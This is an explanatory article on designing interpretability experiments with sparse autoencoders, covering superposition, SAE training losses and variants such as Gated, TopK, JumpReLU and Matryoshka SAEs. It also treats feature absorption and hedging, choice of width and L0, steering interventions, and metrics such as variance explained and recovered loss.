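# Designing interpretability experiments with sparse autoencoders: better features, testable hypotheses and intervention tests

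## What is a sparse autoencoder, and where do experimental choices enter?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that represents the internal activations of a larger network, usually a language model, as a short list of learned features. Researchers use SAEs in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a trained network computes its outputs. Developers design how a language model is trained but don't specify what it learns, and its activations are numbers without labels. An SAE breaks these activations into features that a person can inspect one at a time, such as one that is active on legal text or one that is active on apostrophes. The model may not use these features in its own computation, and a study's conclusion about whether it does depends partly on the experimenter's choices.

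### Tokens, layers and neurons

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, that converts into a probability. Inside the model, each token position has its own vector of several hundred to several thousand numbers, known as the residual stream. The vector starts as an encoding of the token and then passes through a stack of layers, each of which adds something to it. In the transformer, the design behind most current language models, a layer has two parts. Attention brings in information from other positions in the text, and the multilayer perceptron (MLP) transforms the vector at each position separately. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the result as a running sum (leaving out some rescaling steps):

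$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} (\text{Attn}_k + \text{MLP}_k)$$

Here $h_0$ is the token's encoding and $h_\ell$ is the residual stream after layer $\ell$. Since every component only adds to the stream, a researcher can examine each one's contribution and add or subtract vectors by hand.

The MLP multiplies the incoming vector by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to each entry of the result (ReLU, for instance, turns negative numbers into zero), and multiplies by a second matrix to get back to the residual stream. The entries between the two matrices are the neurons. The nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, which gives individual neurons a special status that the residual stream's coordinates lack. One could rotate all of those coordinates and adjust the surrounding weights to match without changing what the model computes. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022),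 in *Toy Models of Superposition*, say that the MLP has a "privileged basis" and the residual stream does not. Researchers train SAEs in both places.

### Why researchers stopped reading single neurons

A natural first way to interpret a neural network is to note what activates each neuron. This partly worked in image models, where researchers found neurons that reliably detect curves. It was harder in language models. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Image models also have neurons like this, including one that responds to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers call these neurons polysemantic. We can infer little about what a model is processing from the fact that one of them is active.

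In 2022 Elhage and colleagues had proposed a possible cause, which they called superposition. A space of *n* dimensions has room for only *n* perpendicular directions, but the number of *almost* perpendicular directions grows exponentially with *n*. A network could therefore represent far more properties of its input than it has neurons by giving each property its own direction and letting the directions overlap slightly. This overlap causes interference, because activity along one direction looks like faint activity along its neighbours. If each property is rarely present, two seldom occur together, so interference stays low.

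Elhage and colleagues showed this in a tiny network that had to compress five properties of unequal importance into two dimensions. When the properties were present most of the time, the network stored the two most important at right angles and dropped the rest. When each was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

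If large models do the same, we should expect polysemantic neurons, because many directions will have a component along each neuron's axis. It then makes sense to look for the directions themselves. Two groups published SAEs that did this in autumn 2023: Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic, and Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*.

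Superposition in large language models is still a hypothesis, as Barez and colleagues stress, and polysemantic neurons can arise without it. Bricken and colleagues give an example in which a model has a single neuron that either fires or does not. Exactly one of four inputs, A to D, occurs at a time, and each calls for a different next token. If the neuron fires only on A, the model predicts A's token perfectly and guesses among the other three, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.8. If it fires on both A and B, the model always guesses between two options, for a loss of ln 2, about 0.7. Training will therefore favour the polysemantic neuron, although nothing here is in superposition. SAEs can also recover interpretable features from models without superposition, so a readable dictionary is weak evidence that a model uses it. Neurons also remain a possible unit of analysis, since recent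 work cited by Barez and colleagues finds MLP neurons more readable than the 2023 papers suggested.

### The equations

An SAE has an encoder and a decoder. Given an activation $h$, the encoder produces a code $z$ with one non-negative number per feature, and the decoder turns the code back into an approximation of $h$. In the notation of Tan, He and colleagues (2026), in *SAEScientist-Bench*:

$$z = \text{Encoder}(h), \qquad \hat{h} = b + \sum_f z_f\, d_f$$

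The number $z_f$ is the activation of feature $f$ on this token. The vector $d_f$ is the feature's decoder direction, which it adds to the reconstruction when active, and $b$ is a fixed offset. The decoder directions form the dictionary, and the number of directions is its width. L0 is the average number of features active on a token. The error term, $h - \hat{h}$, is the part of $h$ that the sum does not capture.

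Dictionaries are wide. Bricken and colleagues took an MLP layer with 512 neurons and concentrated on a dictionary of 4,096 features, though they trained some as wide as 131,072. With eight times as many features as neurons, many different codes can produce the same activation, and recovering the right one looks hopeless, like solving for 4,096 unknowns from 512 equations. It becomes possible only if one assumes that nearly all the unknowns are zero. The loss that Cunningham and colleagues minimise builds that assumption in:

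$$L = \|h - \hat{h}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_f |z_f|$$

The squared error encourages accurate reconstruction. The second term, the L1 penalty, grows with total feature activation, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. Penalizing the number of active features would be more direct, but small changes in activation generally leave that number unchanged, so it provides no useful gradient for training. (Later designs limit the number by other means.) The decoder directions must have length one. Otherwise, the SAE could reduce the penalty without becoming sparser by making a direction ten times longer and its activation ten times smaller.

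This loss has no term for meaning or for what the model later does with the activation. Bricken and colleagues saw this as an advantage, because a feature's effect on the model's output was never used in training and can therefore serve as an independent check.

### One activation, two codes

Suppose activations have just two numbers and an SAE has learned three directions, $d_1 = (1, 0)$, $d_2 = (0, 1)$ and $d_3 = (0.6, 0.8)$, all of length one, with no offset. The activation $h = (1.2, 1.6)$ then has a code with two active features and a code with one:

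$$1.2\,d_1 + 1.6\,d_2 = (1.2,\ 1.6) \qquad\qquad 2.0\,d_3 = (1.2,\ 1.6)$$

Both reconstructions are exact, so the squared error is zero either way. The penalty is 2.8λ for two features and 2.0λ for one. The three features can also be combined. With $d_3$ at any strength $c$ between 0 and 2, setting $d_1$ to $1.2 - 0.6c$ and $d_2$ to $1.6 - 0.8c$ keeps the reconstruction exact, and the activations sum to $2.8 - 0.4c$. The penalty therefore falls steadily as $c$ increases, until only $d_3$ is active at $c = 2$. No exact code has a penalty below 2.0λ, because directions of length one with a total weight below 2.0 cannot reach a point at distance 2.0 from the origin.

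Suppose $d_1$ stands for "blue", $d_2$ for "square" and $d_3$ for "blue square". On the two-feature reading, the model represents colour and shape separately, and later layers can use either one alone. On the one-feature reading, it has a single representation for the combination. The vector (1.2, 1.6) is the same in both cases, so we can't tell from the activation which reading is right. The penalty favours the one-feature code, but accepting that code as a description of the model assumes that the model builds its activations from as few pieces as the dictionary allows.

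Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, use colours and shapes to explain a pattern they found in real SAEs. With three colours and three shapes, a narrow SAE may learn six features, one per colour and one per shape. A wider one may learn all nine combinations, since each coloured shape then needs one active feature instead of two. When they decomposed the features of a large SAE trained on GPT-2, a feature for "Einstein" split into features including "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person".

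There are still decent reasons to assume sparsity. Most text contains no Korean and no HTTP requests, and Cunningham and colleagues point to theory and experiments in which an L1 penalty recovers the directions that generated the data. But Barez and colleagues note that the classical guarantees need nearly perpendicular directions, and they think heavy overlap is probably unavoidable in large language models. In the example, $d_2$ and $d_3$ have a cosine similarity of 0.8. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) points out that many codes fit the same activation, so reading a code as the model's own variables requires a further principle for choosing among them.

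Sparsity can also favour the wrong features. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) uses a simplified mathematical model to analyse what happens when a rich behaviour such as reasoning regularly appears alongside a simple cue, such as a particular word. The code with the lowest sparsity penalty uses one feature for the cue and spreads the rest of the behaviour over many small activations, each of which adds to the penalty. An experimenter who then looks for the "reasoning feature" may well find the feature for the cue instead. The encoder's design also introduces assumptions. *Projecting Assumptions* (2025) shows that each type of SAE suits concepts arranged in a particular way, so two SAEs with similar error and sparsity can recover different concepts from the same model.

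### Changing a feature to see what it does

The loss cannot show that the model uses a feature, so researchers intervene on the model and measure how its output changes. Ablation sets a feature's activation to zero, or to a reference value such as its average. Steering adds a multiple of the feature's decoder direction to the model's activations, $h \leftarrow h + \alpha d_f$. Activation patching replaces activations in one run of the model with those from a run on another input.

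Cunningham and colleagues ablated a feature that is active almost only on apostrophes. This reduced the model's prediction of the letter "s" the most, as expected if the model uses the feature to complete words like "let's". They also patched features between pairs of sentences. In one sentence Alice gave Bob a snack, and in the other a different name replaced Bob's. For each chosen feature they added $(\bar{z}_f - z_f)\,d_f$ to the residual stream, where $\bar{z}_f$ is the feature's activation in the second sentence. Adding only this difference leaves the error term, the part of the activation that the SAE didn't capture, unchanged.

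### Five steps from a model to a claim

To publish a claim such as "this model has a feature for Turkish, and the feature drives its answer", researchers train a dictionary, pick features from it, explain the features, test the explanations and report the outcome. Each of these five steps involves many decisions, and a single decision can change the claim.

One such decision in training is the width, or the number of features in the dictionary. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components*, a plain-language summary of the 2023 work, compares this number to a knob that sets the resolution at which one sees the model. The comparison fits some features, which split as the dictionary grows. For example, a feature for base64, a way of encoding data as text, became three, for letters, digits and encoded ASCII. But Leask and colleagues, who compared GPT-2 dictionaries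 with between 768 and 98,304 features, also found features in the wider ones that carried information the narrower ones had missed, and others that fused several narrow-dictionary features into one. A claim that the model has no feature for something may therefore be true at one width but false at another. Leask and colleagues call the choice of width subjective and advise trying several.

Experimenters usually pick features by ranking them, so they have to choose a ranking criterion. In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) gave Google's Gemma-2-9B the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak", to which the model answers "Turkish" with probability 0.349. FDFI, a recent method that scores features by how their activations vary with the model's output across many prompts, had selected 39 features for this task. Ablating the top-ranked feature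 barely changed the probability. Ablating the one ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403, so that feature had been making the answer less likely on this prompt. Guo and colleagues chose the example after the fact, so it shows that this can happen but not how often. Tan and colleagues found a related gap when AI agents searched a Gemma dictionary for features. The best agents' features were nearly as good as those chosen by experts at separating texts about a concept from similar-looking texts, but much worse at steering.

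Researchers commonly explain a feature by showing a language model some texts on which the feature is active and asking for a description. A second model call then scores the description by how well it predicts the feature's activations on other texts. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) varied the corpus, the random draw of examples, the explaining model and the wording of the explanation. Together these accounted for more of the variance in scores than the type of SAE did, on all four scoring methods and both language models they tested. In the smaller model, for the score based on simulating a feature's activations, the random draw alone accounted for 59% of the variance and the type of SAE for less than 7%. On three of the four methods, the ten best-scoring features under one draw overlapped with the ten best under another about as much as expected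 by chance, so a list of a model's "most interpretable features" could depend on the draw. Average scores hardly changed, so a paper that reports only averages would not reveal the problem.

To ablate a feature, the experimenter must choose a reference value to replace its activation. Suppose a feature has an average activation of 0.5 but is inactive on the prompt under study. Setting it to zero changes nothing, so the experimenter records no effect. Setting it to its average adds $0.5\,d_f$ to the model's activation, which may well change the answer. Both procedures are called ablation, so readers can't tell which question the experiment answered unless the paper specifies the reference value.

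When reporting results, the experimenter chooses which features to show. Barez and colleagues list cherry-picked examples among the field's persistent problems, along with missing baselines and unreported failures. The paper by Cunningham and colleagues includes both selected and unselected features. They searched for the apostrophe feature they use as a case study, but elsewhere they list the first five features of a dictionary in its arbitrary order. Each of the five has a machine-written description and a score for how well that description predicts the feature's activations, where 1 is perfect. The description of the feature for the letter "W" and words that begin with it scored 0.55, and the one for legal terms scored 0.19. The description "actions performed by a subject or object" scored −0.11, so it is misleading about when that feature is active. Readers who saw only the apostrophe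 feature would think an SAE's features were much easier to interpret than readers who saw only those five.

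## How can training produce better features?

Researchers have found several ways an SAE can lower its training loss by learning worse features. For example, it can learn a feature for words starting with S that doesn't activate on "short". Most SAE designs now in use were introduced to fix one of these problems, and some made another problem worse.

### Shrinkage

The L1 penalty reduces activations that ought to be large as well as ones that ought to be zero. Take an SAE with one feature whose direction is exactly right, and suppose that an activation of 1 would give perfect reconstruction. Training minimises

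$$(1 - z)^2 + \lambda z$$

which is lowest at $z = 1 - \lambda/2$. With λ = 1, the activation comes out at ½. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, use this example to illustrate shrinkage, the systematic underestimation of feature activations.

Because of shrinkage, ablating this feature removes only half of the activation's component along its direction and leaves the other half in the error term. The experimenter may then see a weak effect and wrongly conclude that the model makes little use of the direction. Scaling the activations back up after training only partly fixes this, because Rajamanoharan and colleagues found that the penalty also distorts the directions that the SAE learns.

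In a standard SAE, the encoder gives each feature a score, $a_f = w_f \cdot h + b_f$, and the activation is the score with negative values set to zero. One number thus settles both whether the feature is active and how strongly. The Gated SAE uses two numbers, a gate score $g_f$ and a magnitude $m_f$:

$$z_f = \mathbf{1}[g_f > 0]\cdot \max(0, m_f)$$

The first factor is 1 if the gate score is positive and 0 otherwise. The sparsity penalty applies only to the gate, so it no longer pulls the magnitude down. A gate that is either open or closed gives training no gradient, however, so the loss penalises the positive part of the gate score and also requires these scores to reconstruct $h$ by themselves, through a frozen copy of the decoder:

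$$L = \|h - \hat{h}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_f \max(0, g_f) + \|h - \hat{h}_{\text{frozen}}(\max(0, g))\|^2$$

On models with up to 7 billion parameters, Rajamanoharan and colleagues found that their SAEs needed about half as many active features as standard SAEs to reach similar fidelity. Each training step takes up to 50% more computation, so they gave the standard SAEs 50% more features to compensate.

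Gated SAEs are now mostly history. Their gate and magnitude share the same encoder direction, so the gate amounts to a threshold on the magnitude. The JumpReLU SAE has this threshold and drops the rest of the machinery:

$$z_f = \begin{cases} a_f & \text{if } a_f > \theta_f \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \qquad\qquad L = \|h - \hat{h}\|^2 + \lambda \|z\|_0$$

Here $\|z\|_0$ is the number of active features, and training learns a separate threshold $\theta_f$ for each feature. The count gives no useful gradient, so training estimates one from the scores near the threshold. In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) chose JumpReLU for a suite of SAEs on Alibaba's Qwen3 models, citing earlier work in which it slightly outperformed the Gated and TopK designs.

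### Fixing the number of active features

A TopK SAE keeps the K highest-scoring features on each token and sets the others to zero. It needs no sparsity penalty, which removes the cause of shrinkage. The experimenter can also choose L0 directly instead of adjusting λ to reach it. The main term of the loss is $\|h - \hat{h}\|^2$. The drawback is that every token gets K features, whether it is a comma or a rare technical term.

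BatchTopK, also from 2024, relaxes this by choosing the highest scores across a whole batch of tokens. Suppose K = 2 and the batch has two tokens, with feature scores of 5, 4, 3 and 0.1 on the first and 2, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 on the second. TopK keeps 5 and 4 on the first token and 2 and 0.3 on the second. BatchTopK keeps the four highest of all eight scores (5, 4, 3 and 2), so the first token gets three features and the second gets one, which still averages two per token.

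After training, a token's code shouldn't depend on the other tokens in its batch, so researchers replace BatchTopK's batch rule with one fixed threshold for all features. This turns the SAE into a JumpReLU SAE. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) describes BatchTopK and JumpReLU as the state of the art.

### Dead features

Some features in a wide dictionary are never active, and ordinary training can't easily revive them. A feature whose activation is always zero contributes nothing to the reconstruction, so the reconstruction error has no gradient for its weights. A dictionary with a nominal width of 65,536 may therefore have far fewer usable features.

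Developers deal with this by adding an auxiliary loss. In its usual form, it takes the features that have been inactive for a long time and trains them to reconstruct whatever the active features missed:

$$L_{\text{aux}} = \Big\|(h - \hat{h}) - \sum_{f\ \in\ \text{dead}} z_f\, d_f\Big\|^2$$

Only this term uses the scores of the dead features, which fall outside the top K. TopK, BatchTopK and recent JumpReLU SAEs normally include such a term with a small weight, while L1 SAEs usually don't.

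### Splitting and absorption

A live feature can still cover the wrong set of inputs. In the milder case, called splitting, several narrower features replace a general one, as when the base64 feature became three. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) studied splitting in Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's public collection of SAEs for its Gemma 2 models. One of these SAEs has a feature for tokens that start with a capital L and another for tokens that start with a lower-case l. Chanin and colleagues consider such a split fairly harmless because both features are easy to find and use together. Splitting becomes a problem when the general category matters. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives the example of a dictionary with features for commas, periods and question marks but none for punctuation, which may be the category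 the model uses.

Absorption is harder to notice, because the general feature survives with gaps. It arises when one concept implies another, as "short" implies "starts with S". Let *p* be the direction for the parent concept, "starts with S", and *c* the direction for the child, "short". Both have length one and they are perpendicular. On most words that start with S, $h = p$. On "short", $h = p + c$, which an SAE can represent in two ways:

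$$1\cdot p + 1\cdot c \qquad\text{or}\qquad \sqrt{2}\cdot\frac{p + c}{\sqrt{2}}$$

The first encoding uses a separate feature for each concept, with an L0 of 2 and an L1 of 2. The second uses one merged feature, with an L0 of 1 and an L1 of about 1.41. Both reconstruct $h$ exactly. An SAE with room for two features can learn *p* and the merged direction, and use *p* on every S word except "short", so the parent feature does not fire when the child is present. If 30% of activations contain the parent alone and 10% contain both parent and child, using the merged feature lowers the average L1 from 0.50 to 0.44 and the average L0 from 0.50 to 0.40.

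The encoder can produce this pattern with simple weights. If the parent feature's encoder direction is $p - c$, its score is 1 when $h = p$ and 0 when $h = p + c$. Training can also arrive there gradually. Suppose the parent's encoder direction is $p - \delta c$ and the child's decoder direction points along $c + \delta p$. Reconstruction is perfect for any δ between 0 and 1, and with decoder directions of length one the total activation on "short" is

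$$(1 - \delta) + \sqrt{1 + \delta^2}$$

This falls steadily from 2 with no absorption (δ = 0) to 1.41 with full absorption (δ = 1). Chanin and colleagues prove the result for a version where the child's decoder direction can grow longer, which makes the decrease larger.

The fixes for shrinkage don't help with absorption. In the example, absorption cuts L1 by 29% and halves the number of active features, so limiting that number directly encourages absorption at least as much as penalising L1. *C²R* (2026) proves that both the L1 penalty and TopK favour splitting and absorption over the correct features when reconstruction is equally good. It argues that the problem comes from judging sparsity one sample at a time, and proposes penalising inconsistency across the samples in a batch.

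The "short" example comes from a real SAE, trained on layer 3 of Gemma-2-2B. Feature 6510 looks like a detector for tokens starting with S, and as a classifier it has an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.81. It does not activate on "short", but feature 1085, which responds to variants of that word, does. To test whether feature 1085 carried the spelling information instead, Chanin and colleagues trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that learns a direction in the model's activations from labelled examples. Feature 1085's decoder direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the "starts with S" probe, about a fifth of feature 6510's. But its activation on "short" was about five times as large, so it contributed about as much along the probe direction.

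They then asked the model for the first letter of "short". Ablating feature 1085 reduced the model's preference for S far more than ablating any other feature. When they removed the probe's direction from feature 1085 and repeated the ablation, the effect almost disappeared. A researcher who ablated only feature 6510 would have found no effect on this word and might have wrongly concluded that the model doesn't use first-letter information for it.

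Absorption appeared in every SAE tested, including hundreds of public ones, and was more common in wider and sparser SAEs. The measure used probably underestimates absorption, because it counts a case only if the general features are completely inactive and a single other feature clearly dominates. Toy experiments also showed partial absorption, where the parent feature stays active at a much lower level. Partial absorption occurred even when the child feature appeared without the parent 5% of the time, so it doesn't require a strict hierarchy.

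### Matryoshka SAEs

Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, reduce absorption by training several dictionaries inside one another, like the Russian dolls. The first $m_1$ features must reconstruct the activation on their own, then the first $m_2$, and so on up to the full width:

$$L = \sum_{m \in \{m_1, \dots, m_n\}} \|h - \hat{h}_m\|^2 + \alpha L_{\text{aux}}$$

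Here $\hat{h}_m$ is the reconstruction from the first $m$ features. General features help on more inputs than specific ones, so they tend to end up in the smallest dictionary. Suppose this dictionary contains the parent feature for *p* but has no room for "short". On $h = p + c$, its squared error is 1 if the parent is active and 2 if the parent is inactive. Absorption now increases this dictionary's error, because the merged feature isn't there to reconstruct *p*.

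Bussmann and colleagues trained Matryoshka SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, using the BatchTopK rule and five nested dictionaries ranging from 2,048 to 65,536 features. At an L0 of 40, the absorption rate was 0.05, compared with 0.49 for ordinary BatchTopK SAEs. The Matryoshka SAEs needed an average of one feature per first letter, compared with three for the ordinary SAEs. They also isolated concepts better, so ablating one concept affected other concepts less.

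Matryoshka SAEs had modest drawbacks. They explained 70% of the variance in the model's activations instead of 72%, and took about 50% longer to train. Automated explanation scores were about the same for both designs despite the large difference in absorption, so a good score doesn't rule out absorption. Texts chosen because a feature is active on them rarely include words like "short", where the feature should be active but isn't.

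*Tree SAE* (2026) also argues for learning features as a hierarchy, because feature splitting gets worse as dictionaries grow. But nesting dictionaries creates another problem because the inner ones are narrow.

### Hedging

When a dictionary has fewer features than the data has concepts, one feature can lower the reconstruction error by also representing part of a second concept. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) call this hedging in *Feature Hedging*. They studied an SAE with a single feature, using the same kind of parent and child as before. In their data, 30% of activations are $p$ and 10% are $p + c$.

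The feature ought to be *p*, which gives an average squared error of 0.10, all from the missing *c*. But if the encoder and decoder share a direction that tilts about 17 degrees towards *c*, to roughly $0.96p + 0.29c$, the average error falls to about 0.07. The SAE now reconstructs the parent slightly less well when it appears alone and much better when the child is also present. The best feature under this loss is therefore a mixture of *p* and *c*. Chanin and colleagues found that adding an L1 penalty didn't move the minimum.

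Hedging doesn't require one concept to imply the other. If two concepts tend to avoid each other, the feature picks up a *negative* component of the one it doesn't represent. The differences from absorption matter when choosing a width:

| | Absorption | Hedging |
|---|---|---|
| What it improves in the loss | Sparsity | Reconstruction |
| What it requires | One concept that implies another, at least most of the time | Any correlation between concepts |
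| Which concepts have a feature | Both | Only one |
| Effect on the feature | Silent on some inputs where it should be active | Contains part of another concept |
| Effect of a wider dictionary | Worse | Better |

To measure hedging in real SAEs, Chanin and colleagues added 64 new features to a trained dictionary and continued training. If the old features' decoder directions had included components of the missing features, those components should shrink, shifting the old directions along the new ones. The researchers measured this shift and subtracted the shift expected along random directions. In Gemma-2-2B, hedging was severe at widths of 4,096 and below and declined as width grew, but was still present at 65,536. In one case, they added a single feature, which responded to style sheet links in HTML. The old feature that changed most responded to "rel", an HTML attribute that often introduces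 such links.

Matryoshka SAEs reduce absorption but increase hedging. Hedging adds a component of the child feature to the parent's encoder direction, and absorption subtracts one, so Chanin and colleagues tried to make the two cancel by giving each nested dictionary its own weight $\beta_m$ in the loss. In a toy example with one parent and three children, an inner weight of 0.25 gave almost exactly the right features. On Gemma-2-2B, the best results mostly came from giving each dictionary about 0.75 times the weight of the next larger one. This beat both ordinary and standard Matryoshka SAEs on splitting, probing and one test of concept removal. Heavier inner weights did better on a second, similar test, and the researchers couldn't explain why. They don't expect one set of weights to suit every feature.

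### How many features should be active?

Researchers often compare SAEs by plotting reconstruction error against L0, and judge the one with lower error at a given L0 to be better. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested this method on synthetic activations, for which they knew the true features and how many were active on average.

The smallest test had five features, about two of them active at a time, and the first was positively correlated with each of the other four. An SAE with an L0 of 2 learned all five correctly. Another SAE, which started from the correct solution and was trained with an L0 of 1.8, moved away from that solution, and the other four features each picked up a component of the first.

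A larger test had 50 features and a true L0 of 11. At an L0 of 5, the trained SAE had a reconstruction error of 2.73, while an SAE built from the true directions had an error of 4.88, so choosing between them by reconstruction would have rejected the correct dictionary. Setting L0 too low damaged all the features, while setting it too high mixed some but left many correct. SAEs whose L0 was lowered from 20 to 11 during training learned the right features, but those whose L0 was raised from 2 to 11 never fully recovered.

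Nobody knows the true L0 of a language model, or whether it has one, since the question assumes a definite set of underlying features. As a rough guide, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose the average absolute cosine similarity between pairs of decoder directions:

$$c_{\text{dec}} = \frac{1}{\binom{n}{2}} \sum_{f < g} |\cos(d_f, d_g)|$$

where *n* is the width. Features that mix in the same correlated concepts point in more similar directions, so this number should be low when there is little mixing. In the synthetic tests it was lowest at the true L0. In Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, it rose sharply once L0 fell below about 200, which was also where small sets of features performed best as classifiers across more than 100 tasks. Many public SAEs have an L0 below 100. The curve for one Gemma layer was nearly flat over a wide range, though, and the two researchers trust the measure more for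 ruling out a low L0 than for picking the best one.

The best L0 also depends on the task. In the earlier study of first letters, Chanin and colleagues found the cleanest features at an L0 of about 25 to 50 in Gemma's first 13 layers and 50 to 100 in the later ones, though the results varied by letter. The best L0 may also differ between features in one SAE. At an L0 of 750, a BatchTopK SAE seemed to have some features active too often and others not often enough. JumpReLU SAEs performed better at high L0, probably because each feature has its own threshold. In the synthetic tests, they also settled near the correct L0 over a wide range of penalty weights.

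Setting L0 too low also affects steering, because adding one feature's direction then adds parts of many correlated concepts at once, perhaps in combinations that never occur in text. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect that this explains some of the disappointing results of steering with SAEs.

### Width and data

More features don't always make a better SAE, because widening a dictionary reduces hedging but increases splitting and absorption. He et al. compared dictionaries of about 16,000 and 65,000 features on Qwen3-1.7B at the same L0. For SAEs trained on attention outputs, the wider dictionary preserved the language model's performance less consistently, and at one early layer it also reconstructed activations poorly. They suggest splitting and absorption as the cause but didn't test this. Bussmann et al. found that Matryoshka SAEs stayed stable or improved on almost all of the study's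 measures as dictionaries grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 features, while other designs often got worse.

Training data affects which features an SAE learns because absorption, hedging and the mixing at low L0 all depend on which concepts occur together. In the five-feature test, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso kept the true directions the same but made the correlations negative. The four affected features then contained a negative component of the first feature instead of a positive one. An SAE trained on code could therefore learn different features from one trained on novels, even if the language model represented every concept identically in both.

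An SAE can learn useful features even when its training text doesn't match the behaviour under study. He et al. trained their SAEs on educational web pages, although the Qwen3 models they studied were tuned to follow instructions. They still found features that could steer the models towards refusing requests.

### Training against the model's output

Every loss so far penalizes errors of the same size equally, whatever their direction, but the language model may ignore some directions and depend heavily on others. Bussmann et al. saw signs of this when their Matryoshka SAEs reconstructed activations slightly worse than BatchTopK SAEs but, at higher L0, preserved the model's next-token predictions about as well. He et al. found that raising L0 from 80 to 160 barely changed the variance explained but generally improved the model's predictions when reconstructions replaced its activations.

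An SAE can instead train on the output directly. The developer replaces $h$ with $\hat{h}$, runs the rest of the model, and compares the resulting next-token probabilities with the original ones:

$$L = D_{\text{KL}}\big(P(\cdot \mid h)\,\|\,P(\cdot \mid \hat{h})\big) + \lambda \sum_f |z_f|$$

The first term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two sets of probabilities match. This favours features that affect the output, but each training step must now run and differentiate through the later layers. The loss also doesn't require $\hat{h}$ to resemble $h$, so an SAE could produce the right output through computations that the model doesn't normally use. A feature's effect on the output is also no longer the independent check that Bricken and colleagues valued, because training has already used it.

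### Training for clean interventions

Even if each feature tracks one concept, steering with it can disturb other concepts. Adding $\alpha d_f$ to an activation changes its component along another feature's direction $d_g$ by $\alpha\, d_f \cdot d_g$. In the earlier example of coloured shapes, the directions for "square" and "blue square" had a cosine similarity of 0.8, so adding one unit of "blue square" also added 0.8 along "square".

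Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026), in *Superposition Without Interference?*, try to reduce this interference by making decoder directions nearly orthogonal. They prove, for a simplified linear model, an upper limit on how far an intervention's actual effect can stray from the intended one. The limit rises with the average squared cosine between decoder directions. They therefore add this overlap to the loss of a TopK SAE:

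$$L = \frac{\|h - \hat{h}\|}{\|h\|} + \lambda \sum_{f < g} (d_f \cdot d_g)^2$$

The overlap can't reach zero, because a dictionary of 65,536 directions has to fit into the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma-2-2B. The Welch bound implies that the root-mean-square cosine between pairs of directions is at least about 0.02. Comparing every pair at every training step would take too much computation, so Miller and colleagues apply the penalty to 1,024 randomly chosen features at a time.

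The first of two training stages uses the penalty to fine-tune an existing SAE on a dataset of mathematical problems. The second stage freezes the SAE's decoder and inserts the SAE after layer 13 of the language model. It then fine-tunes the model and the SAE's encoder to predict the next token, so the model adapts to the dictionary.

The main test used 12 features for male first names and 30 word problems about a man or boy. When the feature for the original name was active, the intervention set it to zero and inserted another name's feature at a strength of 200. Trying every ordered pair of names on every problem gave 3,960 cases. With the strongest penalty, the new name appeared in the model's answer 74.9% of the time, compared with 62.2% for an SAE that went through the same training without the penalty. Accuracy on the problems did not differ significantly. In another example, the intervention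 replaced the feature for "Mike" with one that responds to words like "aquarium". The model wrote about Aquaman instead and still got the right answer, 624 pages.

In a smaller experiment on Llama-3.2-1B, the new name also appeared more often as the penalty grew. Miller and colleagues then measured how much each swap changed the model's text and its active features. Both changed slightly less with the strongest penalty than with no penalty, but more with the two weaker penalties. When they swapped animals instead of names, the new animal appeared 93.4% of the time with the strongest penalty and 90.6% with no penalty, which they consider comparable.

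The SAE trained with the strongest penalty also used only about two thirds as many features as the unpenalised one. The main test is fairly easy in one respect, as Miller and colleagues acknowledge, because changing a character's name doesn't change the arithmetic. A harder test would change a concept the answer depends on and check that the answer changes correctly. The features also describe the fine-tuned Gemma, and the original may not organise its concepts in the same way, so the method is more useful for building a model that people can edit than for explaining an existing one.

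## How can one tell whether one SAE is better than another?

Nobody has a list of the features a language model uses, so researchers can't check an SAE's dictionary against it and have to rely on indirect measures. Since early 2025, several groups have tested these measures. SAEs that had learned little scored high on some popular ones, and scores on two measures fell as training went on.

### Reconstruction and recovered loss

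The size of the reconstruction error depends on how large a model's activations happen to be, so researchers usually report the variance explained:

$$1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|h - \hat{h}\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|h - \bar{h}\|^2}$$

Here $\bar{h}$ is the average activation. Perfect reconstruction scores 1, and an SAE that always returned the average would score 0.

Recovered loss measures how well the model still predicts text when reconstructions replace its activations. If $L(h)$ is the model's normal next-token loss, $L(\hat{h})$ its loss with reconstructions and $L(0)$ its loss with zeros in their place, the score is

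$$\frac{L(0) - L(\hat{h})}{L(0) - L(h)}$$

Recovered loss can make an SAE look better than it is, because the baseline replaces activations with zeros, which usually ruins the model. Suppose the loss is 2.5 normally, 12.5 with zeros and 2.8 with reconstructions. The recovered loss is 97%, yet the model's typical probability for the correct next token has fallen by about a quarter.

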